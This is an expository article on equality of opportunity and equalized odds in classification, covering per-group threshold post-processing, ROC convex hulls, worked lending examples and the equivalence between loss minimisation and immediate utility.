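# Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning: Threshold Adjustment and Decision-Maker Utility

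## What does equality of opportunity require of a classifier?

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for computer systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It requires that people who would succeed (in the case of a loan, those who would repay) have the same chance of a positive decision whichever protected group they belong to. Protected groups are defined by race, sex, religion or another attribute covered by anti-discrimination law. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion and a way to meet it without changing the existing model, by choosing a separate cutoff on the model's score for each group.

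Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, trace criteria similar to equality of opportunity back to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Thorndike suggested different thresholds for different groups in 1971, but his criterion was that the share of people predicted to succeed in each group should match the share who do succeed.

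### From a score to a decision

A lender has to decide whether to make a loan before knowing whether the applicant will repay it. The lender does know some of the applicant's features, such as income, unpaid debts and how promptly the person has paid bills. Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for a rule connecting features to outcomes in past cases, where both are recorded, that will also hold for new cases.

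Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. D is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it refuses, and A is the applicant's group. The success probability p is the probability that Y = 1 given everything observed about the applicant. Nobody sees p directly, but the lender has a score for each applicant, with higher scores meant to indicate a higher p. In the United States, for example, FICO credit scores run from 300 to 850.

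The lender turns the score into a decision with a threshold rule, granting a loan to everyone who scores at or above a chosen cutoff. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a web page by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt that accompanies the 2016 paper, lets the reader move the cutoff for a simulated bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. With a low cutoff the bank lends to many people who default, and with a high one it turns away many who would have repaid. If the score were exactly p, the probability of repayment, the most profitable cutoff would be 0.7, where the expected gain, 300p, equals the expected loss, 700(1 − p).

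### Counting the mistakes

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts applicants into four cells by decision and outcome and counts the applicants in each. The two matrices below use invented numbers for a lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (Y = 1, D = 1) | 48 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused (Y = 1, D = 0) | 16 | 16 |
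| Would default, gets the loan (Y = 0, D = 1) | 12 | 4 |
| Would default, refused (Y = 0, D = 0) | 24 | 64 |

In the first group 64 people would repay, and in the second 32 would. Four rates, plus the overall approval rate, summarise how the lender treats each group.

| Rate | Meaning | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of people with Y = 1 who receive D = 1 | 48/64 = 75% | 16/32 = 50% |
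| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people with Y = 0 who receive D = 1 | 12/36 = 33% | 4/68 = 6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of people with D = 1 who have Y = 1 | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | Share of people with D = 0 who have Y = 1 | 16/40 = 40% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants who receive D = 1 | 60% | 20% |

The PPV is the same in both groups, so a manager who looks only at the loans made finds that 80% of borrowers in each group repay, and may well conclude that the lender holds everyone to the same standard. But an applicant who would repay has a 75% chance of a loan in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, explain the difference by who is in the denominator. The TPR and the FPR are the shares of applicants approved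 among those who would repay and those who would default, respectively, while the PPV and the FOR are the shares who would repay among those approved and those rejected.

The original papers differ in how they code outcomes and decisions. Work on credit often treats default as the "positive" class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies pretrial detention, and the decision there that corresponds to D = 1 is to detain someone.

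### Why deleting the group does not help

Removing A from the data does not stop a model from using group membership, because other features can reveal the group. Hardt and his co-authors call these features "redundant encodings", and they reject the approach, which they call "fairness through unawareness", for this reason. *Classification* gives the example of a visit to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a slight correlation with being female in the United States, far too slight to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they identify sex with high accuracy. If a model relied on A, deleting A and retraining produces essentially the same classifier, which now uses the proxies instead. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, uses postal addresses as a proxy in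 the same way.

Ignoring group membership can also cause unintended harm. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented students in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer who looks for talent among economics graduates, without regard to group, would miss the minority's most talented students. The employer needs to know a candidate's group to judge what an economics degree indicates about talent. Wattenberg and colleagues show a related problem in a simulation of loans to two groups that are equally likely to repay but have different score distributions. The most profitable single cutoff gives one group fewer loans, both overall and among those who would repay.

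### Two objections to equal approval rates

If ignoring the group fails, one might look at the results and require the approval rate to be the same in every group. This is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1).

Dwork and colleagues grant that demographic parity neutralises redundant encodings, since a decision that is statistically independent of the group cannot be a disguised test for group membership. But they argue that it is inadequate as a notion of fairness, and Hardt and colleagues take up this criticism in two objections.

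One objection to demographic parity is that it permits careless selection. Suppose the lender approves 60 people in each group, choosing carefully in the first and at random in the second. The approval rates match, but in the second group only about 19 of the 60 borrowers will repay, and 13 of the 32 people who would have repaid are turned down. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to build up a bad record that will "justify" turning the group away later. A lender with little past data on a group will also select badly from it, even in good faith.

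The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. Suppose the lender could foresee every outcome and set D = Y. It would approve 64 people in one group and 32 in the other, which violates demographic parity. To comply at, say, 48 loans per group, the lender would have to refuse 16 people it knows will repay and lend to 16 it knows will default. *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016), a short post for a general audience, gives a medical example. Heart failure is substantially more common in men than in women, and a prediction of it that was uncorrelated with sex would be worse for everybody.

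This second objection holds only to the extent that Y, the recorded outcome, is trustworthy. If Y reflects past injustice, a predictor that reproduces it perfectly is not a good goal. *Classification* concedes this and adds that the problem applies equally to any use of supervised learning with such an outcome.

### The definitions

The two objections suggest comparing similar people across groups. People who would repay a loan have a similar claim to one, whatever their group, so we should compare how the groups are treated among those people. Hardt and colleagues turn this idea into two criteria.

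Equalized odds holds if D and A are independent conditional on Y. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups this amounts to

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

For y = 1, the equation means that the TPR is the same in both groups, and for y = 0, that the FPR is. Other writers call this criterion "separation". A score also satisfies it if the score is independent of A given Y, and any single cutoff on such a score gives decisions that satisfy it too.

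Equal opportunity keeps only the half that concerns people who would succeed:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equality of opportunity requires the true positive rate (TPR) to match across groups, but places no constraint on how people who would default are treated. The lender in the tables violates it, with a TPR of 75% in the first group and 50% in the second. To reach 75% in the second group, it would have to approve 24 of the 32 people who would repay instead of 16. How many more defaulters it would approve along with those eight depends on how well the score separates people who would repay from people who would default. Finding the cutoffs that equalize the TPRs at the lowest cost requires a separate computation.

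A perfect predictor passes both tests. If D = Y, then every group a has a TPR of Pr(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = 1 and an FPR of Pr(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = 0, however much repayment rates differ between groups.

Equalized odds prevents careless selection in the example, but equal opportunity alone does not. If a lender approved a random 75% of the second group, it would match the first group's TPR, but the second group's FPR would be 75%, compared with 33% for the first. The lender would satisfy equal opportunity while making 24 good loans and 51 bad ones in the second group. Compared with demographic parity, equal opportunity shifts the burden of careless selection to the lender, which absorbs the losses from defaults while people who would repay keep their 75% chance of a loan. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit because the lender is the one who can fix the problem, by collecting better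 data. In the meantime, the group can still acquire a poor repayment record.

Another family of criteria conditions on the decision. PPV parity requires the PPV to be the same in every group, and FOR parity requires the FOR to be the same. For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency requires both. The lender in the tables satisfies PPV parity but not FOR parity, so it does not satisfy sufficiency. A perfect predictor satisfies sufficiency as well as equalized odds, because its PPV is always 1 and its FOR is always 0. The argument from perfect prediction therefore counts against demographic parity but does not single out equal opportunity as the right replacement. A classifier with imperfect predictions generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once.

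Calibration is the corresponding property of a score. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share s of the people with score s have Y = 1. A single cutoff on such a score can still produce different PPVs across groups. If most approved applicants in one group have scores near 0.9, and most of those in the other have scores near 0.75, the PPVs will differ even though each score corresponds to the same probability that Y = 1 in both groups.

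### What the test looks at

All the criteria above for decisions can be checked from the eight counts in the first table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of the decision (or the score), the outcome and the group, and not on the features or the inner workings of the model. This is useful in practice because many scores are proprietary and outsiders have no other information. Dwork and colleagues had proposed a different type of criterion, under which any two people who are similar with regard to the task must receive similar treatment. It requires a measure of how similar two people are, and they describe justifying the availability of such a measure as among the most challenging aspects of their approach. The limitation of oblivious criteria is that two situations with quite different causes can produce the same eight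 counts, and then no oblivious test can distinguish them.

The eight numbers in the table are also hard to obtain. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so someone has to fill in the two rows with D = 0 from other evidence. In their study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues defined the outcome as whether a person had fallen at least 90 days behind on any account, which is available regardless of what a particular lender decided.

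### One cutoff per group

Neither definition determines which classifier to use. A lender that refuses everyone, for example, has a TPR and an FPR of zero in every group and so satisfies equalized odds. Choosing a classifier also requires an objective. Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each combination of decision and outcome, then minimise the expected loss among the decision rules that meet the criterion. For equal opportunity, the solution is one cutoff per group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues introduced the term "immediate utility" for an equivalent objective, the expected value of D(Y − c), where c is the cost of a positive decision.

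The solution therefore depends on what is maximised and what is held equal across groups, and a lender or a regulator could make either choice differently. If one of these choices changes, a cutoff for each group may no longer be the best rule. Baumann and colleagues proved that under PPV parity the most profitable rule can be to approve everyone *below* a cutoff in one of the groups and turn away its most promising applicants. The question is still under study, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives optimal rules for the case in which fairness depends on what the people decided about stand to gain or lose.

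## How are the group thresholds found?

Researchers call the method of Hardt and colleagues post-processing because it changes only the last step, from the model's output to a decision. A lender can apply it to a score that another company built. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests the method in eight evaluations and gives a similar reason for choosing it: it works with any classifier already in production.

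Equal opportunity, equalized odds and the expected loss depend on only two numbers per group, the FPR and the TPR. Any way of turning a group's scores into decisions can therefore be represented as a point on a plane, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The method finds the achievable points for each group, selects those that minimize the expected loss while satisfying the chosen criterion, and converts them to thresholds.

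### Derived predictors

Let R be the model's output, either a score or a yes-or-no decision. A derived predictor uses only R and group membership A, and may be randomised. Two applicants from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of a loan, even if their applications differ in other ways.

To choose the function, the lender needs the joint distribution of R, A and Y, which in practice means a sample of past cases with all three recorded. It then needs only a new applicant's score and group to apply the function. Hardt and colleagues treat the joint distribution as known and set sampling error aside.

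### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender has only the model's decision D and no score. A derived predictor then consists of four probabilities. Let q(d, a) be the chance that a person in group a gets a loan under the new rule if the old decision was d. The new rates in group a are

new TPR = q(1, a) · TPR + q(0, a) · (1 − TPR),

new FPR = q(1, a) · FPR + q(0, a) · (1 − FPR).

If both probabilities are 0, the lender refuses everyone, which gives the point (0, 0). If both are 1, it approves everyone, which gives (1, 1). Keeping the old decisions gives (FPR, TPR), and reversing all of them gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Intermediate probabilities give every point inside it, and no derived predictor can achieve a point outside.

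Equalized odds requires a single point that lies in both groups' parallelograms. Equal opportunity requires a point in each parallelogram, with the same true positive rate. The new rates and the expected loss are both linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best rule is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers can solve quickly.

The lender in the earlier tables can serve as an example. Its point is (33%, 75%) in the first group and (6%, 50%) in the second. Count each refused repayer and each approved defaulter as one mistake, which makes 48 mistakes among the 200 applicants. The linear program then has these solutions:

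| | Original decisions | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: chance of a loan after an old "yes" | 100% | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Second group: chance of a loan after an old "no" | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |
| TPR, first and second group | 75%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 61.4%, 61.4% |
| FPR, first and second group | 33.3%, 5.9% | 22.2%, 5.9% | 27.3%, 27.3% |
| Expected mistakes | 48 | 60 | 65.5 |

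The equal-opportunity solution leaves the second group unchanged and lowers the first group to 50% by rejecting a random third of the people the lender had approved. Raising the second group to 75% would be worse for the lender, with 72 mistakes. Without a score, the lender cannot tell which of the 80 people it refused are better risks, so it would have to approve half of them at random, gaining 8 good loans and 32 bad ones.

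The program always has a solution, because refusing everyone satisfies equalized odds. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, post-processing a non-trivial yes-or-no predictor can always produce a non-trivial one that satisfies equalized odds. The best solution may not be unique. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives the program for a lender that minimises mistakes. If exactly half of all applicants would repay, adding the same constant to all four probabilities leaves the total number of mistakes unchanged, because the extra good loans offset the extra bad ones. Two lenders with identical data could then adopt noticeably different rules that are both optimal.

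### Starting from a score

A score carries more information than a yes or no, so it makes more combinations of false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR) achievable. As the cutoff falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the point (FPR, TPR) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and traces the ROC curve. Each group has its own curve, which bends further towards the top left corner when the score better separates people who would repay from people who would default.

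The lender can also reach points between those on the curve. Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved in *Realisable Classifiers* (1998) that choosing at random between two classifiers can yield any point on the straight line that joins them. To get an FPR of f from classifiers with FPRs of f₁ and f₂, the lender uses the second with probability (f − f₁)/(f₂ − f₁). For example, if the FPRs are 0.3 and 0.5, choosing each classifier with equal probability gives an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR equal to the average of their TPRs.

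Adding all these lines to the curve gives its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. When the classifiers are cutoffs on a score, choosing between two of them at random means that the lender refuses everyone below the lower cutoff, approves everyone above the higher one, and draws lots for those in between. Hardt and colleagues show that mixing two cutoffs is enough to reach any point in the hull.

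*Equal opportunity* requires the same TPR in every group, so the lender picks points at the same height. At any height, the best point for the lender is the one furthest to the left, which has the fewest loans to defaulters and lies on the edge of the hull. If the ROC curves are continuous, some fixed cutoff in each group gives exactly the desired TPR without a lottery. But continuity doesn't guarantee that this cutoff gives the fewest loans to defaulters. For that, the curve must also have no dents, which is true when the score ranks people correctly by p.

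Real scores come from finite data, so their ROC curves move in steps. Fairlearn, an open-source library that implements the method, therefore randomises between neighbouring cutoffs even when it equalises only the TPR. In a documentation example that predicts hospital readmission, it uses a cutoff for women of 0.110 with probability 0.628 and 0.096 otherwise, and a cutoff for men that is almost always 0.104. The randomisation here affects only a narrow band of scores.

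*Equalized odds* requires the same point for every group, and that point must lie inside every group's hull. Fixed cutoffs are usually not enough, because two ROC curves may cross only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), or at a point that makes a poor trade-off. At each FPR, the group with the least informative score has the lowest hull, which determines the highest TPR that all groups can share.

### Searching for the best point

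To locate the best point on a curve, it helps to draw lines that join points with the same expected loss. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give their slope as

(loss from approving a defaulter × share with Y = 0) / (loss from refusing a repayer × share with Y = 1).

The best point is on the highest of these lines that still touches the hull. If defaults are costly or common, the lines are steep and the best point is near the bottom left, where the lender approves few people.

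For equal opportunity, the points in the two groups have to move together. Hardt and colleagues use a ternary search over the common TPR. For any candidate TPR, the lender can read off each group's cutoff and FPR, and add up the losses. As the TPR rises along a hull, each further step costs a larger increase in the FPR, because the lender has to reach further down the ranking. The total loss is therefore a convex function of the TPR, with a single valley. The search proceeds as follows:

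1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the loss at the two TPRs that divide the interval into thirds.
3. Discard the outer third next to the worse of the two, since the minimum cannot lie there.
4. Repeat until the interval is as narrow as desired, then use the cutoffs for that TPR.

The same search works for equalized odds if it runs along the upper edge of the common region. With a finite sample, each hull is a polygon, and Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead solve the problem as a linear program.

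### A worked example: equal opportunity

In this example, two groups are of equal size and each person's score is p. In group 1, p is uniform on [0, 1]. In group 2, it has density 2(1 − p), so low values are more common. The average of p is the share of people who would repay, which is half in group 1 and a third in group 2. With c = 0.5, the immediate utility of approving a person is p − 0.5 on average, and the rule that maximises utility also minimises mistakes.

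To find the TPR at a cutoff t, divide the share of the group who would repay and have p ≥ t by the share who would repay:

Group 1: TPR = 2 ∫ p dp = 1 − t²,

Group 2: TPR = 3 ∫ 2p(1 − p) dp = 1 − 3t² + 2t³,

where both integrals run from t to 1. The same calculation for people who would default gives FPRs of (1 − t)² in group 1 and (1 − t)³ in group 2.

Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves everyone with p ≥ 0.5. The TPR is then 75% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, the same gap as in the earlier tables. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the TPRs differ because repayers in group 2 more often have a p below 0.5. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender earns 125 units from group 1 and 41.7 from group 2.

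Equal opportunity requires cutoffs t₁ and t₂ with 1 − t₁² = 1 − 3t₂² + 2t₂³. Each common TPR gives one such pair, and the ternary search finds the pair with the highest utility. It first compares TPRs of 1/3 and 2/3, which yield 66.7% and 93.8% of the unconstrained utility, so it discards everything below 1/3. It then compares 5/9 and 7/9, which yield 91.2% and 85.4%, and discards everything above 7/9. After 18 rounds, the remaining interval is less than 0.1 percentage points wide.

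In this example algebra leads to the same place. Consider the people right at a cutoff t. Each is worth t − 0.5 to the lender, and a fraction t of them would repay. If a share π of the group would repay, raising the TPR by a small amount x means approving an additional share πx/t of the group, which changes utility by π(t − 0.5)x/t. At the best common TPR, these changes must cancel out across the two groups:

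(t₁ − 0.5)/(2t₁) + (t₂ − 0.5)/(3t₂) = 0, or 3/t₁ + 2/t₂ = 10.

Together with the requirement of equal TPRs, this gives t₁ ≈ 0.596 and t₂ ≈ 0.402. The TPR is 64.4% in both groups, and the lender keeps 94.0% of the unconstrained utility.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, derived an explicit formula for the cutoffs that minimise mistakes under equal opportunity, and it provides a check. In this example the formula becomes

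t₁ = 1/(2 − 4θ) and t₂ = 1/(2 + 6θ),

where 4 and 6 are one over the shares of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, 1/4 and 1/6. A single unknown, θ, moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions from 0.5 until the TPRs match. That happens at θ ≈ 0.081, which gives the same two cutoffs.

Both cutoffs move away from 0.5, the most profitable value. The lender now refuses people in group 1 with p between 0.5 and 0.596, on whom it would have made money on average, and approves people in group 2 with p between 0.402 and 0.5, on whom it expects a loss. Group 1 also goes from having the higher FPR to having the lower one. At the common cutoff, defaulters in group 1 were twice as likely to get a loan as those in group 2 (25% against 12.5%). Under equal opportunity, they are less likely to get one (16.3% against 21.3%).

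### The same example under equalized odds

Equalized odds closes this remaining gap. Eliminating t from the formulas for the rates gives the two ROC curves:

Group 1: TPR = 2·FPR^(1/2) − FPR,

Group 2: TPR = 3·FPR^(2/3) − 2·FPR.

Both curves are concave. Group 1's curve minus group 2's equals v³(1 − v)²(2 + v), where v = FPR^(1/6). This difference is positive everywhere between the endpoints, so group 1's curve lies strictly above group 2's there. The region common to both hulls is therefore group 2's hull, and the best common point lies on group 2's curve.

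Of all applicants, 5/12 would repay and 7/12 would default, so the lines of equal loss have a slope of 7/5. Group 2's curve has a slope of 2t/(1 − t) at cutoff t. The two slopes are equal at t₂ = 7/17 ≈ 0.412, where the FPR is 0.204 and the TPR is 0.631. The lender keeps 86.5% of the unconstrained utility.

The formula that Hardt and colleagues print for this step omits the shares 5/12 and 7/12. It weights the two error rates by their losses alone, which is correct only if half of all applicants would repay. Cruz and Hardt's version includes the shares. Without the shares, the calculation would give an FPR of 0.296 and a TPR of 0.741, and the lender would keep only 81.5%.

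A fixed cutoff gives group 2 the required TPR of 63.1% and FPR of 20.4%, but no fixed cutoff gives group 1 both rates. In group 1, a cutoff of 0.607 gives the required TPR but an FPR of only 15.4%, while a cutoff of 0.549 gives the required FPR but a TPR of 69.9%. The score separates repayers from defaulters too well in group 1 to meet both rates with a fixed cutoff, so the lender has to randomize some decisions.

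If the lender draws group 1's cutoff T at random, the TPR is 1 − E[T²] and the FPR is 1 − 2E[T] + E[T²]. To meet the required rates, T must have a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.172. A fixed cutoff has a standard deviation of zero, so no fixed cutoff meets both requirements. The lender can meet them by flipping a fair coin to choose between 0.411 and 0.754, which are one standard deviation either side of the mean.

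| | Common cutoff | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, group 1 | 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.411 or 0.754, by coin toss |
| Cutoff, group 2 | 0.5 | 0.402 | 0.412 |
| TPR, groups 1 and 2 | 75.0%, 50.0% | 64.4%, 64.4% | 63.1%, 63.1% |
| FPR, groups 1 and 2 | 25.0%, 12.5% | 16.3%, 21.3% | 20.4%, 20.4% |
| Approval rate, groups 1 and 2 | 50.0%, 25.0% | 40.4%, 35.7% | 41.7%, 34.6% |
| Utility per 1,000 applicants in each group | 125.0 + 41.7 | 120.4 + 36.3 | 106.9 + 37.3 |
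| Share of unconstrained utility | 100% | 94.0% | 86.5% |

About four-fifths of the loss under equalized odds comes from group 1, where the lender discards information. Repayers in group 2 don't benefit from this, and their TPR is slightly lower than under equal opportunity. Philosophers call it "leveling down" when the better-off group does worse and the worse-off group does no better in absolute terms, and Fairlearn's documentation warns of this effect.

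### Which lottery?

The coin toss is one of many lotteries that give group 1 the same TPR and FPR, and hence the same utility, but treat individual applicants very differently. The table compares four. The last column gives the share of group 1 who get a different decision than they would under the original cutoff of 0.5.

| Rule for group 1 | Chance of a loan at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 | Decisions changed |
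|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse below 0.512; approve 85.5% of the rest | 0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 8.3% |
| Approve above 0.633; approve 8.0% of the rest | 8.0% | 8.0% | 100% | 16.3% |
| Toss a fair coin between cutoffs 0.411 and 0.754 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Use cutoff 0.549, but ignore the score for 13.7% of people and approve 20.4% of those at random | 2.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 11.1% |

Equalized odds and the lender's utility give no reason to prefer one of these rules over another, so the choice needs another criterion. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also pick target points in the groups' ROC hulls and then mix cutoffs to reach them. They minimise the expected number of decisions that change. The first rule does best by that criterion. The approval rate must fall from 50% to 41.7% whichever rule is used, and the first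 rule changes only as many decisions as that fall requires. But it rejects one in seven of the applicants who are almost certain to repay.

The last rule follows Fairlearn's approach. The library's documentation describes this as "pulling" the higher ROC curve towards the diagonal, where decisions ignore the score. In the documentation's example with hospital data, patients listed as Asian have the highest curve. To equalise the odds, the software ignores the scores of 44.5% of these patients and predicts readmission for 51.1% of that subgroup, chosen at random. *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for Cruz and Hardt's error_parity software, describes a similar construction with at most two cutoffs and, if necessary, a purely random classifier.

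Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined how such lotteries affect individuals by applying the two-cutoff version to credit scores of black and white borrowers. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 had a 50% chance of a loan, and so did one with a score of 25, who was 6.6 times as likely to default. One with a score of 24.5 had no chance, although the risk of default was only 1.03 times as high as at 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had at any score. Small and colleagues replace the constant chance between the cutoffs with one that rises continuously with the score. This makes better use of the score and reduces the jumps at the cutoffs, while keeping the group rates equal.

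### Allowing a small gap

Randomisation is needed to make both rates exactly equal across groups. Cruz and Hardt relax equalized odds so that the groups' TPRs may differ by up to r, and likewise their FPRs. Each group then has its own point in its own hull. The limits on the differences between these points are linear, so the problem remains a linear program. In one of their examples, r = 0.05 was enough to make randomisation unnecessary.

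In the two-group example with a permitted gap of five percentage points, the best rule also uses a fixed cutoff for each group, 0.574 for group 1 and 0.419 for group 2. The true positive rates are 67.0% and 62.0%, and the false positive rates are 18.1% and 19.6%. The lender keeps 96.2% of the unconstrained utility, compared with 86.5% under exact equalized odds and 94.0% under exact equal opportunity.

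## What utility does the method maximise, and why are thresholds optimal?

A lender can try to minimise the cost of its mistakes or maximise the profit from its loans. Hardt and colleagues took the first approach, with a loss ℓ(d, y) that depends only on the decision d and the outcome y. The loss therefore doesn't vary among defaults, or among refusals of people who would have repaid.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues took the second approach. Their immediate utility can also be written in terms of p:

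E[D(Y − c)] = E[D(p − c)],

where the cost c lies between 0 and 1. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to approve everyone with p ≥ c, because those are the people whose approval adds to the total.

### From loss to immediate utility

The two objectives always pick the same rule. To see why, let F be the cost of a false positive, meaning the extra loss from approving a defaulter instead of refusing them: F = ℓ(1, 0) − ℓ(0, 0). Let M be the cost of a false negative, the extra loss from refusing someone who would repay: M = ℓ(0, 1) − ℓ(1, 1). For an applicant with success probability p, approval instead of refusal changes the expected loss by

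(1 − p)F − pM = −(F + M)(p − c), where c = F/(F + M).

Adding this up over everyone the lender approves gives

expected loss = loss from refusing everyone − (F + M) · E[D(Y − c)].

The loss from refusing everyone is constant, and F + M is positive as long as mistakes incur a loss. The rule that minimises expected loss under any given fairness constraint therefore also maximises immediate utility under that constraint. Menon and Williamson (2017) prove the same identity in *The cost of fairness in classification*, with F and M scaled so that F = c and M = 1 − c.

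Only the ratio of the two costs matters for c:

| Setting | Cost of approving a defaulter | Cost of refusing a repayer | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Simulated bank of Wattenberg and colleagues | $700 | $300 | 0.70 |
| Credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues | 82 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Simulated bank of Baumann and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |

Wattenberg and colleagues' bank has the same payoffs as one that pays out $700 for every loan and gets $1,000 back from those who repay. In units of $1,000, its profit on each loan is Y − c, with c = 0.7. In the credit-score study, c = 0.82, so an unconstrained lender approves people in each group down to the score at which 82% of that group repay.

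The formula also works when correct decisions have payoffs. In one recidivism example, Baumann and colleagues assign a payoff of 1 to each correct decision, −10 to a false positive and −1 to a false negative. Then F = 1 + 10 = 11 and M = 1 + 1 = 2, so c = 11/13, or about 0.85, which is the cutoff they report.

The two objectives rank rules identically but give different percentage changes. In the two-group example with c = 0.5, equal opportunity reduces immediate utility by 6.0% but increases mistakes by 4.0%, from 500 to 520 per 2,000 applicants. A percentage loss from a fairness constraint is therefore hard to interpret unless the objective is also stated.

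Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could have used the costs of the two errors instead, but they prefer c because they think it better reflects the trade-off policymakers face. In their setting, D = 1 means detaining a defendant before trial, and Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The first term of the utility, E[DY], is proportional to the number of violent crimes prevented, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. They call the utility "immediate" because it leaves out the long-term and systemic effects of a decision rule. It also assigns the same cost to every violent crime and the same cost to every person's detention.

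Baumann and colleagues swap the two objectives in a footnote, crediting Hardt and his co-authors with "immediate utility" and Corbett-Davies and his co-authors with loss minimisation. The slip doesn't affect their results because, as they point out, both objectives are special cases of their own decision-maker utility. But it can mislead readers into looking for a definition of immediate utility in the 2016 paper. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) uses the formula for immediate utility and attributes it correctly.

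### Why the score and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues show in Proposition 5.2 that, for any loss function and any oblivious criterion, some optimal rule uses only the group and the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true p given all the features and the group. Even if an applicant's file contains hundreds of features, a decision-maker with this score cannot do better by using those features in other ways, such as treating two people in the same group with the same p differently.

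Suppose 200 applicants from one group all have a repayment probability of p = 0.6. Half have high incomes and large debts, and the other half have low incomes and no debts. A lender that approves only those with high incomes makes 100 loans and expects 60 borrowers to repay. If it ignored income and tossed a coin for each of the 200, it would also expect to make 100 loans and see 60 repaid. Both rules have the same expected count in every cell of the confusion matrix and the same expected loss. An oblivious criterion depends only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group, so if the income rule meets it, the coin toss does too.

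The general proof replaces the coin toss with a random draw. Take any rule D = f(X, A), where X stands for the features. When an applicant with score r and group a arrives, the lender randomly draws the features X′ of someone with the same score and group, and decides according to f(X′, a). The new decision depends only on r, a and chance. Because Y is either 0 or 1, its probability p fully determines its distribution, so among people with the same p and group, the features give no further information about Y. The new decision therefore has the same joint distribution with the score, group and outcome as the old one, and so the same loss and fairness properties.

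This step would fail if Y were, say, the amount repaid, because two applicants with the same expected repayment could differ in risk, and the score would not capture that. The argument also fails for criteria that refer to the features. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss a criterion that requires equal detention rates among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions. The best rule then needs a separate cutoff for each combination of group and criminal record.

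Proposition 5.2 does not show that the best rule is a threshold. A lender's best rule could still be to approve people with middling scores and refuse those with the highest. Under some oblivious criteria, such as PPV parity, the best rule can refuse the top scorers. A proof that thresholds are optimal for equal opportunity therefore has to use a property specific to the true positive rate.

### The exchange argument

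Corbett-Davies and colleagues give such a proof in their Theorem 3.2, for a closely related criterion. They require the false positive rate (FPR) of detention to be the same in every group, which means that among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, the same share of each group must be detained. They prove that the best rule under this constraint detains everyone whose risk p is at or above a cutoff for their group.

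The proof starts with any rule that satisfies the constraint but does not follow a cutoff in one of the groups, and improves it:

1. Find the cutoff t that would detain the same share of that group as the current rule. Since the current rule is different, it must detain some people below t and release an equal number above t.
2. Release some of the low-risk detainees, and detain the same number of high-risk people in their place. Low-risk people are more likely to be harmless, so fewer harmless people are now in detention and the FPR falls.
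3. Bring the FPR back up to its original level by releasing fewer of the low-risk people. The new rule detains as many harmless people as the original one, but more people in total.
4. All the additional detainees would have committed a violent crime. Each of them adds 1 − c to the utility, so the new rule is better.

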